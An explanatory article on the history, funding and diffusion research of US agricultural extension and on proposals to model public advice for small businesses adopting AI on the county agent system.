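# Agricultural extension services as a model for public guidance on AI adoption

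## What is agricultural extension, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

Agricultural extension is organised advice and teaching, usually public, that brings research findings to farmers and rural households and carries their problems back to researchers. Most countries have some version of it. The best known is Cooperative Extension in the United States, which land-grant universities run and federal, state and county governments fund jointly. Land-grant universities receive federal support in return for teaching, research and public outreach. Extension staff include county agents, who live in a county and advise the people there. Since 2025, several American writers and officials have looked to this system as a model for helping citizens and small businesses decide whether and how to use artificial intelligence.

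Suppose a soybean grower finds patches of stunted, yellowing plants in July. The cause could be poor drainage, a potassium shortage, herbicide left in the soil from last year, or the soybean cyst nematode, a microscopic worm that feeds on the roots. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a grower who guesses wrong can lose a season. The grower calls the county extension office, and an agent drives out, digs up a few plants, asks what grew in the field before and what the grower sprayed on it, and bags some soil from the edge of a patch. If the agent can't identify the cause from the roots, the soil goes to a laboratory at the state's land-grant university, where a statewide specialist in soybean diseases interprets the result.

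Suppose it is the nematode. The specialist knows which resistant varieties have held up in that part of the state because researchers at the university's experiment station, which tests crops and methods under local conditions, have grown them there side by side. The agent adapts the specialist's advice to the grower's rotation and budget, usually for little or no charge. The agent also learns that the pest is in the county and can raise it at the next growers' meeting, and a specialist who gets the same report from four counties has a reason to start a new trial. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), the federal partner in the system, considers it part of county staff's job to collect feedback that shapes later research.

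### The laws that built the system

Farmers' clubs and journals were already spreading new methods in the early 1800s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (2024) traces how Congress built the formal system on top of them in stages. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to sell to support colleges that taught agriculture and the mechanical arts. It led to 56 institutions in the states, the District of Columbia and the territories. Many southern states kept Black students out of these colleges, and the second Morrill Act, in 1890, required such states to support a separate college. Eighteen historically Black institutions have land-grant status because of that law. A 1994 act added tribal colleges.

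The Hatch Act of 1887 funds agricultural experiment stations, which now exist in every state. Local research is useful because soils, pests and weather differ between states and within them, so a result from Iowa may mislead a grower in Georgia. The Act also requires states to spend part of the money on work that combines research with extension.

The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 then paid for people to take the results off campus. Its purpose clause, given in amended form in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Smith-Lever Act*, refers to "diffusing among the people of the United States useful and practical information" on agriculture, home economics and rural energy, and adds "to encourage the application of the same". Extension agents are therefore supposed both to inform people and to get them to act on the information. These duties rarely conflict when the information is about a soybean variety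 that has done well in local trials. They could conflict over AI, where the useful advice to a particular business may be not to adopt a product.

The Hatch Act funded agricultural experiment stations in 1887, and the Smith-Lever Act funded a national corps of extension agents in 1914. By then the stations had been running trials for a generation, so the agents had research results to share with farmers.

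### Who does the work and who pays

Much as in the soybean case, researchers at experiment stations and in university departments produce findings. Specialists, usually based on campus, turn these into recommendations, each covering one subject for a whole state. Agents, whom many states now call educators, deal with the public through farm visits, phone calls, leaflets, meetings and demonstrations, which are trials on a local farm where neighbours can see the result. In rural places the agent is often the only resident with a direct tie to a research institution, according to Torres Lugo and Pingel's *Cooperative Extension as a Transformative Intermediary in Rural Development*.

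The Cooperative Extension System's *2025-2035 Land-grant University Roadmap* (2026) reports over 7,500 local educators across 3,300 counties and similar areas, with links to thousands of campus specialists. That is a little over two educators per area, and not all of them advise farmers, because extension also teaches nutrition, family finance and food safety and runs the 4-H youth clubs. Volunteers greatly expand this workforce. The Texas A&M AgriLife Extension Service (2024), which has 250 offices for the state's 254 counties, reports more than 83,000 volunteers and 25.4 million teaching contacts in a year.

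The soybean grower may well call an independent crop consultant before an extension agent. The National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995) described consultants already giving farmers one-to-one advice on nutrients and pesticides, much as agents once had. Those consultants drew on the universities' extension specialists, so part of the public system's role was to advise them.

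Federal, state and county governments fund extension. The main federal grant under Smith-Lever is divided by formula, with a fifth shared equally among the states, two fifths allocated by rural population and two fifths by farm population. States must match it dollar for dollar from non-federal sources. Mississippi State University Extension calls the counties a "third legal partner", and they often supply offices, local tax money or both. Arrangements differ widely among states. Pingel and Sisneros (2026), in *Cooperative Extension in State Policy*, found that Missouri writes county extension councils into statute, while California leaves extension mostly to its university's general authority. In Tennessee, two universities run separate extension systems and cooperate in the counties.

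The federal share is modest. USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, gives these figures in its budget notes for fiscal year 2027:

| Federal funding, $ million | 2026 | President's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith-Lever formula grants | 325 | 175 |
| Extension at the 1890 universities | 72 | 62 |
| Extension at the 1994 tribal colleges | 12 | 11 |
| Nutrition education for low-income families | 70 | 48 |
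| All extension activities, including smaller programmes | 561.1 | 368.9 |
| Hatch Act grants to experiment stations (separate from extension) | 265 | 0 |

Divided evenly among the 3,300 areas, the 2026 extension total would come to about $170,000 each, before state and county money. The House Appropriations Committee did not adopt the proposed cuts, and the bill it advanced on 30 April 2026 held formula funding flat, according to ECOP Monday Minute's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Agriculture Appropriations Bill* (2026). A comparison from the Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative (2026) shows both Smith-Lever and Hatch at their 2026 levels. Flat funding still slowly loses value to inflation. The Congressional Research Service calculates that federal spending on extension rose in cash terms between 2017 and 2024 but fell from $582.8 million to $561.7 million after inflation.

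The budget figures reflect a dispute over how to fund extension. Formula grants go to the same universities every year, while competitive grants are awarded by peer review, which opens the field to more applicants and ties the money to the merit of a project. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) describes the 2027 request as a move from formula money towards competition, though USDA's tables show its main competitive programme shrinking slightly as well. The universities defend the formula because it pays for staff. Steele's *United States Department of Agriculture Federal Capacity Program Funding* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 survey for the Association of Public and Land-Grant Universities, two thirds of formula money went on personnel and respondents most often named stability as its chief advantage. Steele is a vice president of that association and its members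 receive the money, so the survey is a poor guide to how much funding extension needs. The point about stability is more persuasive, because an agent who has to win a new grant every three years cannot promise to be in the county for ten.

Even the formula money reaches the universities unequally. USDA can waive part of the match when a state is unlikely to pay it for an 1890 university. The university still receives its federal grant, but has less in total than a fully matched one. The tribal colleges have no formula grant for extension and must compete for extension funding.

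Other countries organize extension differently. In much of Asia and Africa, an agriculture ministry employs the field staff directly, and a university may have no part in it. In farmer field schools, which began in Indonesia in 1989, groups of farmers meet through a season to observe a crop and work out what to do about pests, with a facilitator instead of a lecturer. In Denmark, farmers' own associations employ the advisers. The Netherlands and England turned their state advisory services into businesses in the 1990s, and farmers there now buy much of their advice. American proposals for AI are nearly always based on the county agent rather than on these other designs.

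### The proposal to copy it for AI

In *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (January 2025), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, asks Congress to direct public universities to create "AI Extension" programmes. Their staff would visit small businesses as extension agents visited farms.

Extension is proposed as a model for AI mainly because of a shortage of people. Unlike a large company, a shop with four staff cannot assign employees to study what AI might do for it. Public universities employ many people who understand the technology, but they publish in forms that a shop owner cannot use. On this account, the situation resembles that of 1914, when universities had knowledge that was not reaching the people who could have used it.

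Frazier also worries about dependence. Small firms that know little about AI take whatever tools bigger companies offer them, and those that cannot afford the best accounts stay behind larger competitors. Advice would solve only part of this. An adviser can tell a florist that a cheaper product will do, or warn against a contract that is hard to leave, but the florist will probably still buy from a large vendor.

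The remaining reason is that some firms exaggerate what their AI tools can do, and Frazier wants extension staff to teach owners how to spot such firms. The article's example of a tool that disappoints comes from Amazon's use of AI in hiring, where unrepresentative training data can push applicants up the list for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. Teaching this judgement is the closest match to what extension does for farmers, who have always had to weigh salesmen's claims about seeds and sprays. The proposal's largest gap is also here, because an extension agent can contradict a seed salesman only when somebody at the experiment station has grown the seed. Frazier proposes an equivalent of the Smith-Lever Act but not of the Hatch Act, so nobody in the plan has the job of testing AI products on the work that small businesses do.

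Frazier also gives no budget or staff numbers, does not settle which part of a university would employ the advisers or who would oversee them, and sets no rule on whether they could take money, training or free software from AI vendors. Scale alone would be a serious difficulty. Kansas has 273,419 small businesses, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026), or about 2,600 for each of its 105 counties, and Cooperative Extension averages about two educators per county for all its work. These omissions are forgivable in a short opinion piece. Others have since offered designs, including the National Science Foundation's AI-Ready America programme and a House bill, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Help Small Businesses Use AI*, that would use the existing Small Business Development Centers.

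The analogy depends on extension having achieved what its admirers claim. Frazier writes that far more farmers would have gone out of business without extension staff, but offers no evidence. Steele credits the universities' research and extension together with dramatic gains in productivity over a century. Both may be right, but farmers in those years also gained access to tractors, cheap fertiliser, better roads and seed companies with their own sales forces. Farmworkers fell from 30% of the American workforce in 1914 to about 1% of wage and salary workers in 2024, with extension in place throughout. Rising yields and the decline in farm jobs could both have happened whether extension agents made a great difference or very little, so the case for copying them needs studies that separate their contribution from other causes.

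The case for the model also depends on whether the causes of any success extension had can be reproduced for AI. Extension may have worked because an agent stayed in one county for decades, because a trial on local soil gave an answer that held for years, or because the adviser had nothing to sell. An AI programme would need an equivalent for whichever of these mattered, and good results on farms are not evidence that one exists.

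## How do new practices spread, and what can an adviser change?

Research on how farmers take up new practices grew out of studies of one crop, hybrid corn. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than the corn farmers used to grow from saved seed. The gain lasts only one generation, so farmers who switch have to buy seed every year. Iowa farmers started planting hybrid corn in the late 1920s, and by the early 1940s almost all used it. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* recounts that in 1942 the state's experiment station paid the sociologist Bryce Ryan to study how this had happened, hoping that later innovations would spread more easily.

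### Hybrid corn in two communities

Ryan assigned his research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, and they reported the results in 1943. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the field's standard textbook, counts 259 farmers in the study, all but two of whom adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. Only 10% had adopted it by 1933, but 40% had by 1936. Adoption then slowed as fewer farmers remained to convert, so a graph of total adopters over time is S-shaped.

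The average farmer took about nine years to get from first hearing of hybrid seed to adopting it, and much of that time was spent trying it out. *The Diffusion Process* (Bohlen and Beal, 1957), which summarised research for Iowa's extension service, puts the gap between hearing of the seed and first planting it at about five years. Rogers reports that the average farmer took another three or four years to plant nothing else. Together these add up to roughly nine years, so the nine-year figure probably covers the time to full conversion. Every farmer in the study began with part of the crop, typically about an acre.

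Farmers usually first heard of hybrid corn from a seed salesman, but they most often credited neighbours with persuading them. Salesmen mattered more to early adopters, who had few neighbours to ask, and neighbours mattered more to late adopters. This evidence relies on farmers' memories, in some cases of conversations ten years earlier, and a farmer may find it easier to credit a neighbour than to admit that a salesman persuaded him. Rogers also regrets that Gross did not ask which neighbours had persuaded them, because the answers would have shown who influenced whom.

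County agents were not the main source at either step. They do better in Bohlen and Beal's summary, which pools 35 studies of many practices. Government agencies, chiefly extension, ranked second of four sources at every stage from first awareness to settled use, and salesmen ranked last throughout. This probably differs from hybrid corn because nobody was selling some of those practices, such as ploughing along the contour of a slope. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 extension report, gives the similar explanation that salesmen help to create awareness when the new idea involves a commercial product.

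Hybrid corn is the closer precedent for AI tools because both are commercial products, and small firms will probably hear about most tools from vendors. An adviser is more useful later, when the owner has heard the sales pitch and wonders whether it is true. Bohlen and Beal found that farmers suspected salesmen and the mass media of pushing ideas to make a sale, and relied more on government agencies when an idea was complex.

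### Griliches's curve

An economist, Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), asked why some parts of the country had taken up the seed so much earlier and faster than others. Griliches fitted the same kind of curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of an area's corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling where that share levels off. The slope, b, sets how fast the share rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The constant e is about 2.718. When a + bt equals zero, the denominator is 2, so the area reaches half its ceiling in year −a/b.

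Two invented districts both have a = −4. The good corn district has a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 1, and the poor one has a ceiling of 75% and a slope of 0.5. In year 2, a + bt is −2 in the good district, so its share is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%.

| Year | Good corn district | Poor corn district |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 6 | 88% | 20% |
| 8 | 98% | 38% |
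| 12 | 100% | 66% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% |

With a slope of 1, an area goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years. Halving the slope doubles the time.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes the start of each curve mostly to supply. No single hybrid grew well everywhere, so breeders had to develop one for each locality. Griliches dated an area's start from the year it reached 10% hybrid seed. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Seed companies went first where they could sell the most. Public research could alter that order. The Minnesota and Wisconsin experiment stations began breeding early and did more than the size of their states' corn crops would suggest, which helps explain why hybrids moved north faster than south. Most southeastern stations produced little of use until the mid-1940s.

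Once good seed was on sale, profit explains much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, but a 15% gain is nine extra bushels on an acre that yields 60 and only three on an acre that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Larger gains are easier to notice, so farmers need fewer seasons to be sure of them.

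The share of corn land that farmers eventually planted with hybrids also depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Yields there were low and erratic, and the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land, so many farmers were right not to plant it.

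So there was a limit to what persuasion could have done. If an experiment station had supplied the poor district with a suitable hybrid three years sooner, the whole curve would have moved three years to the left, and the average acre would have gained 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 years under hybrid seed. If agents had instead doubled the district's adoption speed from the same 10% starting point, the halfway year would have come about 1.9 years sooner, and the average acre would have gained only 1.4 years. The three years are an arbitrary choice, but the South waited more than ten years longer than the Corn Belt for good hybrids. Frazier's plan for AI provides advisers but nobody to test products, so it would leave out the part that may have mattered most.

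### Profit or neighbours?

Griliches and the sociologists disagreed about what drives adoption. Sociologists had explained why some farmers adopt earlier than others by their education, income, personality and social contacts. Griliches found that measures of living standards did not explain differences between states. He thought such traits help determine which farmers in a place adopt first, but average out across whole regions, leaving profit as the main cause.

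The two sides were partly asking different questions, and a county agent would want both answers. Part of the disagreement is hard to settle with the data because, as Griliches conceded, poor corn land and poor farmers were usually in the same places. The best evidence for the profit explanation comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but still adopted hybrid corn slowly.

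An S-shaped adoption curve isn't enough to show that farmers copied their neighbours. The logistic curve follows the equation dP/dt = bP(1 − P/K), in which growth depends on both how many people already use the new practice (P) and how far that number is from its ceiling (K). We would expect this pattern if farmers copied their neighbours, in the way an infection spreads. But farmers who each worked out the profit for themselves, some sooner than others, could produce much the same curve.

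Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes that profit explains the earliest years of hybrid corn adoption. Griliches's estimate of a 15 to 20% advantage came from sources dated 1940 or later, after Iowa farmers had made their first choices. Sutch instead used field trials that the Iowa experiment station ran from 1926 to 1940, in which hybrids yielded at least 1% more in all but two of 166 comparisons. But farmers also had to pay for the seed, and Sutch concludes that hybrids had no clear economic advantage at planting time in 1936.

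Sutch credits the early spread instead to a "sustained propaganda campaign" by the USDA under Henry A. Wallace, the secretary of agriculture. Wallace had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. Farmers then saw how well one experimental hybrid withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and better varieties followed.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sutch's is about why Iowa farmers started planting hybrid corn, and Griliches's is strongest on why regions differed over the next twenty years. If Sutch is right, public advice had a large effect at the start and persuaded farmers to switch before the evidence justified it. Hybrids improved enough that early adoption turned out well, but a public campaign for a product that did not improve would have cost farmers money.

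### Rogers's account of adoption

Everett Rogers, who trained as a rural sociologist at Iowa State, turned these studies into a general theory. He divides the process of deciding whether to adopt a new practice into the stages of knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. At the knowledge stage people want to know what the practice is and how it works, and mass media can tell them. Later they want to know whether it would work for them, and they mostly ask people like themselves, while few consult scientific studies.

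Rogers explains differences in speed by five attributes, all of them as the potential user perceives them:

- **Relative advantage** is how much better the new practice seems than the old one, in money, convenience or prestige.
- **Compatibility** is its fit with people's values, experience and needs. Bohlen and Beal describe farmers who had earned respect as good judges of seed corn and lost that standing when seed came from a company.
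- **Complexity** is how hard it seems to understand and use.
- **Trialability** is how far people can test it on a small scale. One farmer tried the weedkiller 2,4-D by buying a 69-cent can and spraying his wife's flower garden. Nobody can buy a small piece of a milking parlour.
- **Observability** is how easily other people can see the results.

Rogers also sorts people by when they adopt, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In the Iowa study, the innovators had bigger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and made more trips to Des Moines, the state's largest city. Extension agents find them easy to work with because they seek out research. But their neighbours may not follow them. Bohlen and Beal found that farmers watched the innovators but seldom named them as people they went to for advice. The informal leaders, whom Rogers calls opinion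 leaders, were usually in the early majority. They were only slightly ahead of their followers and could not risk many mistakes. Researchers have since run trials to test whether deliberately picking opinion leaders speeds adoption.

An extension agent is Rogers's typical "change agent", a professional who tries to influence people's decisions on behalf of an outside body. Change agents usually promote new practices, though Rogers says they may also try to slow the spread of undesirable ones.

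Rogers opens with a failed campaign in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, where a health worker spent two years urging 200 families to boil their drinking water and visited 21 of them between 15 and 25 times each. Eleven families took it up. Villagers thought boiled water was for the sick, and explanations about germs did not persuade them. The health worker also overlooked the opinion leaders and concentrated on women whom the others did not see as models. One was known as sickly and boiled water only because custom required it of the ill. The health worker did persuade another, but she came from a highland family and her neighbours still shunned her as an outsider. An adviser who fills an AI workshop with local technology enthusiasts could also miss the opinion leaders.

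### Two uses of AI, scored

Small firms could use AI to draft letters or screen job applicants. These scores are judgements and would differ from firm to firm.

| Attribute | Drafting letters | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Modest: a few minutes saved on each letter | Large for a firm with hundreds of applicants, small for one that hires twice a year |
| Compatibility | High: the owner still reads and signs the letter | Low: many owners think choosing staff is their own job, and discrimination law applies |
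| Complexity | Low | High: an owner can't easily see why one person ranks above another |
| Trialability | High: try one letter and delete it | Low: a live trial affects real applicants |
| Observability | Medium: easy to show a friend on a phone | Low: nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done |

The use of AI to draft letters should spread with little help. An adviser might still warn a business owner not to paste in customers' private details and to check any facts in the draft.

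Applicant screening should spread slowly, judging by its attributes, but these are perceptions, and a vendor can change them without changing the product. A single score out of 100 makes a complex tool look simple, and a demonstration with well-chosen candidates makes the advantage look large.

Advice has more to offer here, because an adviser can arrange a trial that the owner would not have thought of. The owner ranks thirty old applications by hand, the tool ranks the same thirty, and they go through the disagreements together. The trial could expose a bad tool before it rejects anybody, but it could not show that a tool was good, because a firm that hired five of the thirty knows only how those five turned out. To learn more, somebody would have to pool results from many firms, much as an experiment station pools results from many plots. An owner who hires twice a year probably doesn't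 need any of this, and the best advice may be to keep reading the applications.

### Where the theory misleads

Hybrid corn suited nearly every farm in the two Iowa communities, and theories based on such cases tend to equate adoption with success. Rogers warns against this with the example of mechanical tomato pickers, which large Californian growers adopted quickly. The machines cost too much for small growers, and thousands of farmers had to give up tomatoes. Neither adopting nor refusing was a good choice for those small growers, and an adviser who works with one client at a time can do very little about that sort of harm.

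Calling a farmer a "laggard" assumes that the new practice is a good one. Rogers (1960) used the word for the last farmers in central Iowa to adopt either of two new practices, one of which was feeding antibiotics to livestock. In 2017 American regulators ended the use of medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster, out of concern about resistant bacteria. Some of the farmers who held back may have had poor reasons, but their decision on antibiotics looks better now than it did in 1960.

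Late adopters can also be blamed for delays they did not cause. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, framed late adoption as a question about "technological conservatism". That was a reasonable question in central Iowa, where good seed was on sale, but it would have been unfair elsewhere. Griliches cautioned readers against blaming southern farmers for not planting hybrids that did not yet exist.

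In 2007, Iowa state officials worried that too few farmers were using cheap loans for controlling runoff. According to Iowa State University, researchers found that borrowers were very satisfied, but many field staff did not know enough about the loans to promote them. An AI programme that counts only how many businesses adopt a tool would have trouble telling whether low adoption was due to reluctant owners or badly briefed advisers.

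Griliches also concluded that hybrid corn tended to widen the gap between rich and poor regions, because it was most profitable on good land, where seed companies went first and farmers adopted faster. Something similar could happen with AI if vendors build first for industries with many large customers. Advice would help a small firm choose among the products on sale, but it would not create a product that no vendor had found worth making.

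*The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers, 1995) traces how Ryan and Gross's approach to studying diffusion spread among midwestern rural sociologists in the 1950s and 1960s. By the late 1960s those sociologists had lost interest. Valente and Rogers attribute this to a belief that researchers had answered most of the interesting questions, and to a lack of support at a time when American farms were producing too much.

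### Diffusion models applied to AI

Researchers have begun to fit these models to AI, though there are few formal examples. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) reviews several. One applied Rogers's theory to administrators, faculty, staff and students at an American higher education institution, and found that AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. Students and academics are an unusual population, however, and AI might spread quite differently among repair shops. Another study fitted an epidemic model to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

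Any study of AI adoption has to decide what counts as adopting AI. Rogers met the problem in 1954, when an Iowa farmer explained at length the unusual ways he used the weedkiller 2,4-D and Rogers just ticked "adopter". Later researchers called this kind of adaptation re-invention and found that it was common. Users can adapt a general-purpose chatbot far more than farmers could adapt hybrid seed, so a survey may record two firms as users of AI when one uses a chatbot for birthday cards and the other uses one for its accounts. A rise in the number of users counted this way would not help an adviser much in deciding which uses to recommend.

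Roman and Bertolotti's own model tracks technologies rather than people. Each technology's output, demand or performance follows a curve like Griliches's, but with a ceiling that can rise. Growth is ry(1 − y/u), where y is the technology's level, r its growth rate and u the ceiling. The ceiling rises when related technologies develop, so progress in one can restart growth in another that had levelled off. When they add investment to the model and set it too high, the model produces irregular booms and busts. Their simulations give every technology the same growth rate and link each to about five others in a random network of ten, so the results illustrate what could happen and are not a forecast.

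The ceiling on adoption can move, which matters to an adviser because advice can go out of date. Griliches knew that better hybrids would raise the share of land on which they were profitable, but a fixed ceiling fitted the data well in nearly all areas. An adviser in western Kansas could tell a farmer not to bother with hybrid seed on dry land and expect that advice to hold for some years. A florist who hears that an AI ordering tool isn't worth the money may need a different answer after the next release, so the advice would be better if it came with a date for review.

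## How did extension win farmers' trust, and whose trust did it lack?

The farmers in Bohlen and Beal's studies relied more on government agencies than on salesmen when an idea was complicated. This reliance was fairly new. Around 1900, USDA offered southern farmers bulletins and short courses, which had little effect. The man who found a better method had learned it while selling land.

Seaman Knapp had been a farmer, a professor and president of Iowa's agricultural college before he went to Louisiana in 1886 to settle a large tract for its owners. Northern families came by the trainload, but local cattle grazers told them the soil would not grow crops, and they left without buying. Knapp then offered very good terms to one capable midwestern farmer in each township. After these farmers had brought in harvests for two or three years, the land sold easily. When USDA later had Knapp set up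 demonstration farms at public expense, he doubted they would persuade anybody, because he expected farmers to say that they could do as well with government backing.

### The Porter farm

In 1903 a railway president, E. H. R. Green, got the chamber of commerce at Terrell, Texas, to invite Knapp to speak. A committee of eight then raised a fund to cover any loss a local farmer suffered by following Knapp's instructions. True's *A History of Agricultural Extension Work* (1928) puts the fund at $1,000. J. A. Evans, who became one of Knapp's first agents in 1904, remembered it as $900 in recollections included in the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *The History of Extension* (2002).

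Walter Porter volunteered about 70 acres and planted roughly half in cotton and half in corn, trying different varieties, fertilisers and spacings. Bollworms damaged the cotton, and wind and hail damaged the corn, but Porter estimated that he still made $700 more than his old methods would have earned, or about $10 an acre. The estimate covered only one season, but he kept using the new methods. Burkhalter (1919), in *Farming Made Fortune*, reported that Porter was by then living in a $10,000 house and harvesting about a third more per acre than adjoining farms.

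Porter's neighbours had good reasons to believe him. He worked his own land, which got the same hail as theirs, and anyone who doubted the result could go and look. The guarantee helped because a farmer who depended on one cotton crop a year could not afford a failed experiment. The committee had promised to pay only if Porter lost money, and he made a profit, so nobody could put his success down to a subsidy and revive the complaint that anybody can farm well with a backer.

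The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton buds, turned this local trial into a regional programme. It had crossed from Mexico in 1892, and by 1903 it was ruining farmers across much of southern Texas. Cotton farmers lived on credit, and Knapp's *Demonstration Work on Southern Farms* (1910) describes merchants and bankers withholding their usual advances while tenants moved away. The Secretary of Agriculture inspected the Terrell farm that autumn, and Congress then voted $250,000 to fight the weevil. Knapp received $40,000 of this according to True, or $27,000 according to Evans.

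According to Evans, the weevil had not yet reached the Porter farm's part of Texas, so the farm did not prove that cotton could survive it, though extension's own literature often says it did. The farm had tested a way of teaching, and the weevil's spread later brought the money to use it widely. Even then, W. D. Bentley, another early agent, found farmers unwilling to host demonstrations until he joined the farmers' union.

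The host farmers, whom Knapp called demonstrators, each grew 5 to 20 acres of cotton under an agent's direction. They received free seed and fertiliser, and a visit at least once a month. Other farmers could enrol as "cooperators", who received instructions by post and watched the nearest demonstration. Agents told both groups to plant early and use fast-ripening varieties, so that most of the crop was safe before the weevils multiplied. About 7,000 farmers signed up in 1904. Knapp later claimed that the demonstration farms had a million visitors a year, but his own figures, at least 30 visitors to each of the 20,654 farms with full records, come to about 620,000.

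### Local agents and local committees

The early agents each covered ten to twenty counties, so they needed local help. Evans described arriving in Livingston, Texas, where he knew nobody, and asking several men who was "the most progressive man in this town". He had the man they named most often call the businessmen together. In every town he visited, such a group pledged between $50 and $150 for seed and fertiliser, and the whole process usually took two to four hours. At Marlin, according to The Marlin Democrat, the businessmen proposed two farms instead of one, so that people could see the method on both the black land and the bottom land.

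In November 1906 Smith County, Texas, became the first county with its own agent, W. C. Stallings. Weevil damage had been severe that year, and local businessmen and farmers petitioned Knapp for an agent. He agreed on condition that they pay at least half the salary. Knapp had come to think that five or six demonstrations scattered over a county could not change old habits. He wanted that many in every township, which required at least one agent per county. By 1910 there were 450 agents in 455 counties.

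An agent who lives in the county has reason to be careful about advice, because the agent will meet the farmer again after the harvest and the county can stop paying its part of the salary. Shared experience probably helped too, since most of Knapp's first agents were farmers and none, as far as Evans knew, had been to an agricultural college. Extension officers today give a similar account. *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, describes focus groups held in Malawi in March 2025 with about 30 field officers from seven countries. The officers thought trust came from knowing a farmer's circumstances and from ordinary sociability, such as drinking tea or joining in a prayer. But they were describing their own work, and the farmers might have described it differently.

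Knapp appointed county agents mainly on the advice of committees of prominent businessmen and farmers. By the 1960s, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory committee of local residents drew up each county's plan of work. People have more reason to trust a programme they helped to plan, and the agent learns what they want. But the agent usually chose the committee, and was likely to choose people he already knew.

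Farmers could also see the advice change in response to their problems. The rice that Louisiana farmers grew in the 1890s broke in milling, so in 1898 USDA sent Knapp to Asia to look for better varieties, and the Japanese ones he introduced greatly expanded the industry. During the weevil campaign, agents asked farmers to burn their cotton stalks early in the autumn, while the weevils were still on them. Few farmers agreed, so Knapp's office accepted deep ploughing instead where winters were wet enough.

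Some critics complained that Knapp's office wrote all the instructions in Washington, but Knapp replied that the office combined experiment-station results with the practice of the best southern farmers and the observations of travelling agents, and left many details to the farmer's judgement. In 1913 a committee of the agricultural colleges warned that extension workers without regular contact with specialists might, after a few years, be "talking nearly the same things they talked at the outset", so it wanted extension specialists to work inside the university departments that did the research.

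### Sons, daughters and mothers

In 1907 W. H. Smith, a school superintendent in Holmes County, Mississippi, started a corn club for boys. Knapp made corn clubs part of the demonstration work in 1909. Each boy grew an acre of corn, kept accounts of his labour and expenses, and wrote a history of the project. His parents had to agree that the crop and the money belonged to him. Knapp reported that the Holmes County boys averaged 76 bushels an acre in 1909, when their fathers and neighbours averaged about 16.

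The gap overstates what the methods could do on a whole farm, because a boy could put extra work into a single acre. According to True, some boys went to extraordinary lengths for a big yield, and organisers had to restrain them and put more weight on cost and quality. Still, a father could watch the trial from his porch, check the accounts, and copy his son without admitting to a government agent that he had been doing it wrong. Enrolment in the clubs rose from 12,500 in 1909 to 95,000 in 1913, and they grew into 4-H.

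Marie Cromer, a teacher in Aiken County, South Carolina, organised a similar club for girls and had 47 members by the spring of 1910. Each girl grew a tenth of an acre of tomatoes. A portable canning outfit moved around the county as the crop ripened, and mothers came to help. Knapp thought he could not approach farm women directly and saw the girls as the best way to reach them. Ella Agnew in Virginia and then Cromer became home demonstration agents that summer. By July 1914, 279 of the southern programme's 1,151 employees were home demonstration agents.

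Home demonstration gave women an adviser of their own, and a household that knew two agents had more chances to find one useful. Women still need such advisers. Davis and colleagues note that men have traditionally dominated extension and that it can exclude women. The officers they met often approached women farmers with their husbands present or left the women to female colleagues.

### What surveys show

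Most of these stories come from people who ran the programme, none of whom measured trust. Modern surveys measure it, but we cannot determine from them which extension practices earned it.

Farmers trust extension most on conservation. The National Wildlife Federation's *Where Do Farmers Get Information* (2025) cites a 2015 study in which Midwestern farmers ranked university extension and public conservation agencies among their most trusted sources on soil and water. The review adds that farmers tend to be slightly more sceptical of every source than the general public is, which makes sense when a bad decision can lose them a crop.

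Farmers' trust in extension depends on the subject. A survey of 900 farmers in the inland Pacific Northwest, published in 2018, found that they trusted extension most for information about climate change, but trusted other farmers and agribusiness most for decisions about production. Cornell Policy Review's *Cooperative Extension Systems as Models for Effective Rural Communications* cites the climate result as evidence that rural communities trust extension more than other institutions. Dealers have less to sell on climate or soil conservation, which may be why extension has less competition there. The article also cites a 2023 study of 4,000 users of extension programmes, who found the staff and their information "highly reliable". The study did not include people who had never used extension, so it is weak evidence of how much the public as a whole trusts it.

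People may also trust a source but seldom consult it. In 2025 Purdue University asked 1,151 large commercial producers for their main sources of new production and management ideas, and asked farm retailers to guess the answers. Purdue's *When your customers don't rank you first* reports that 25.2% of retailers expected dealers and their publications to come first. The producers instead ranked farm media first, according to *Ag Media Leads Farmer Information Sources* (2026).

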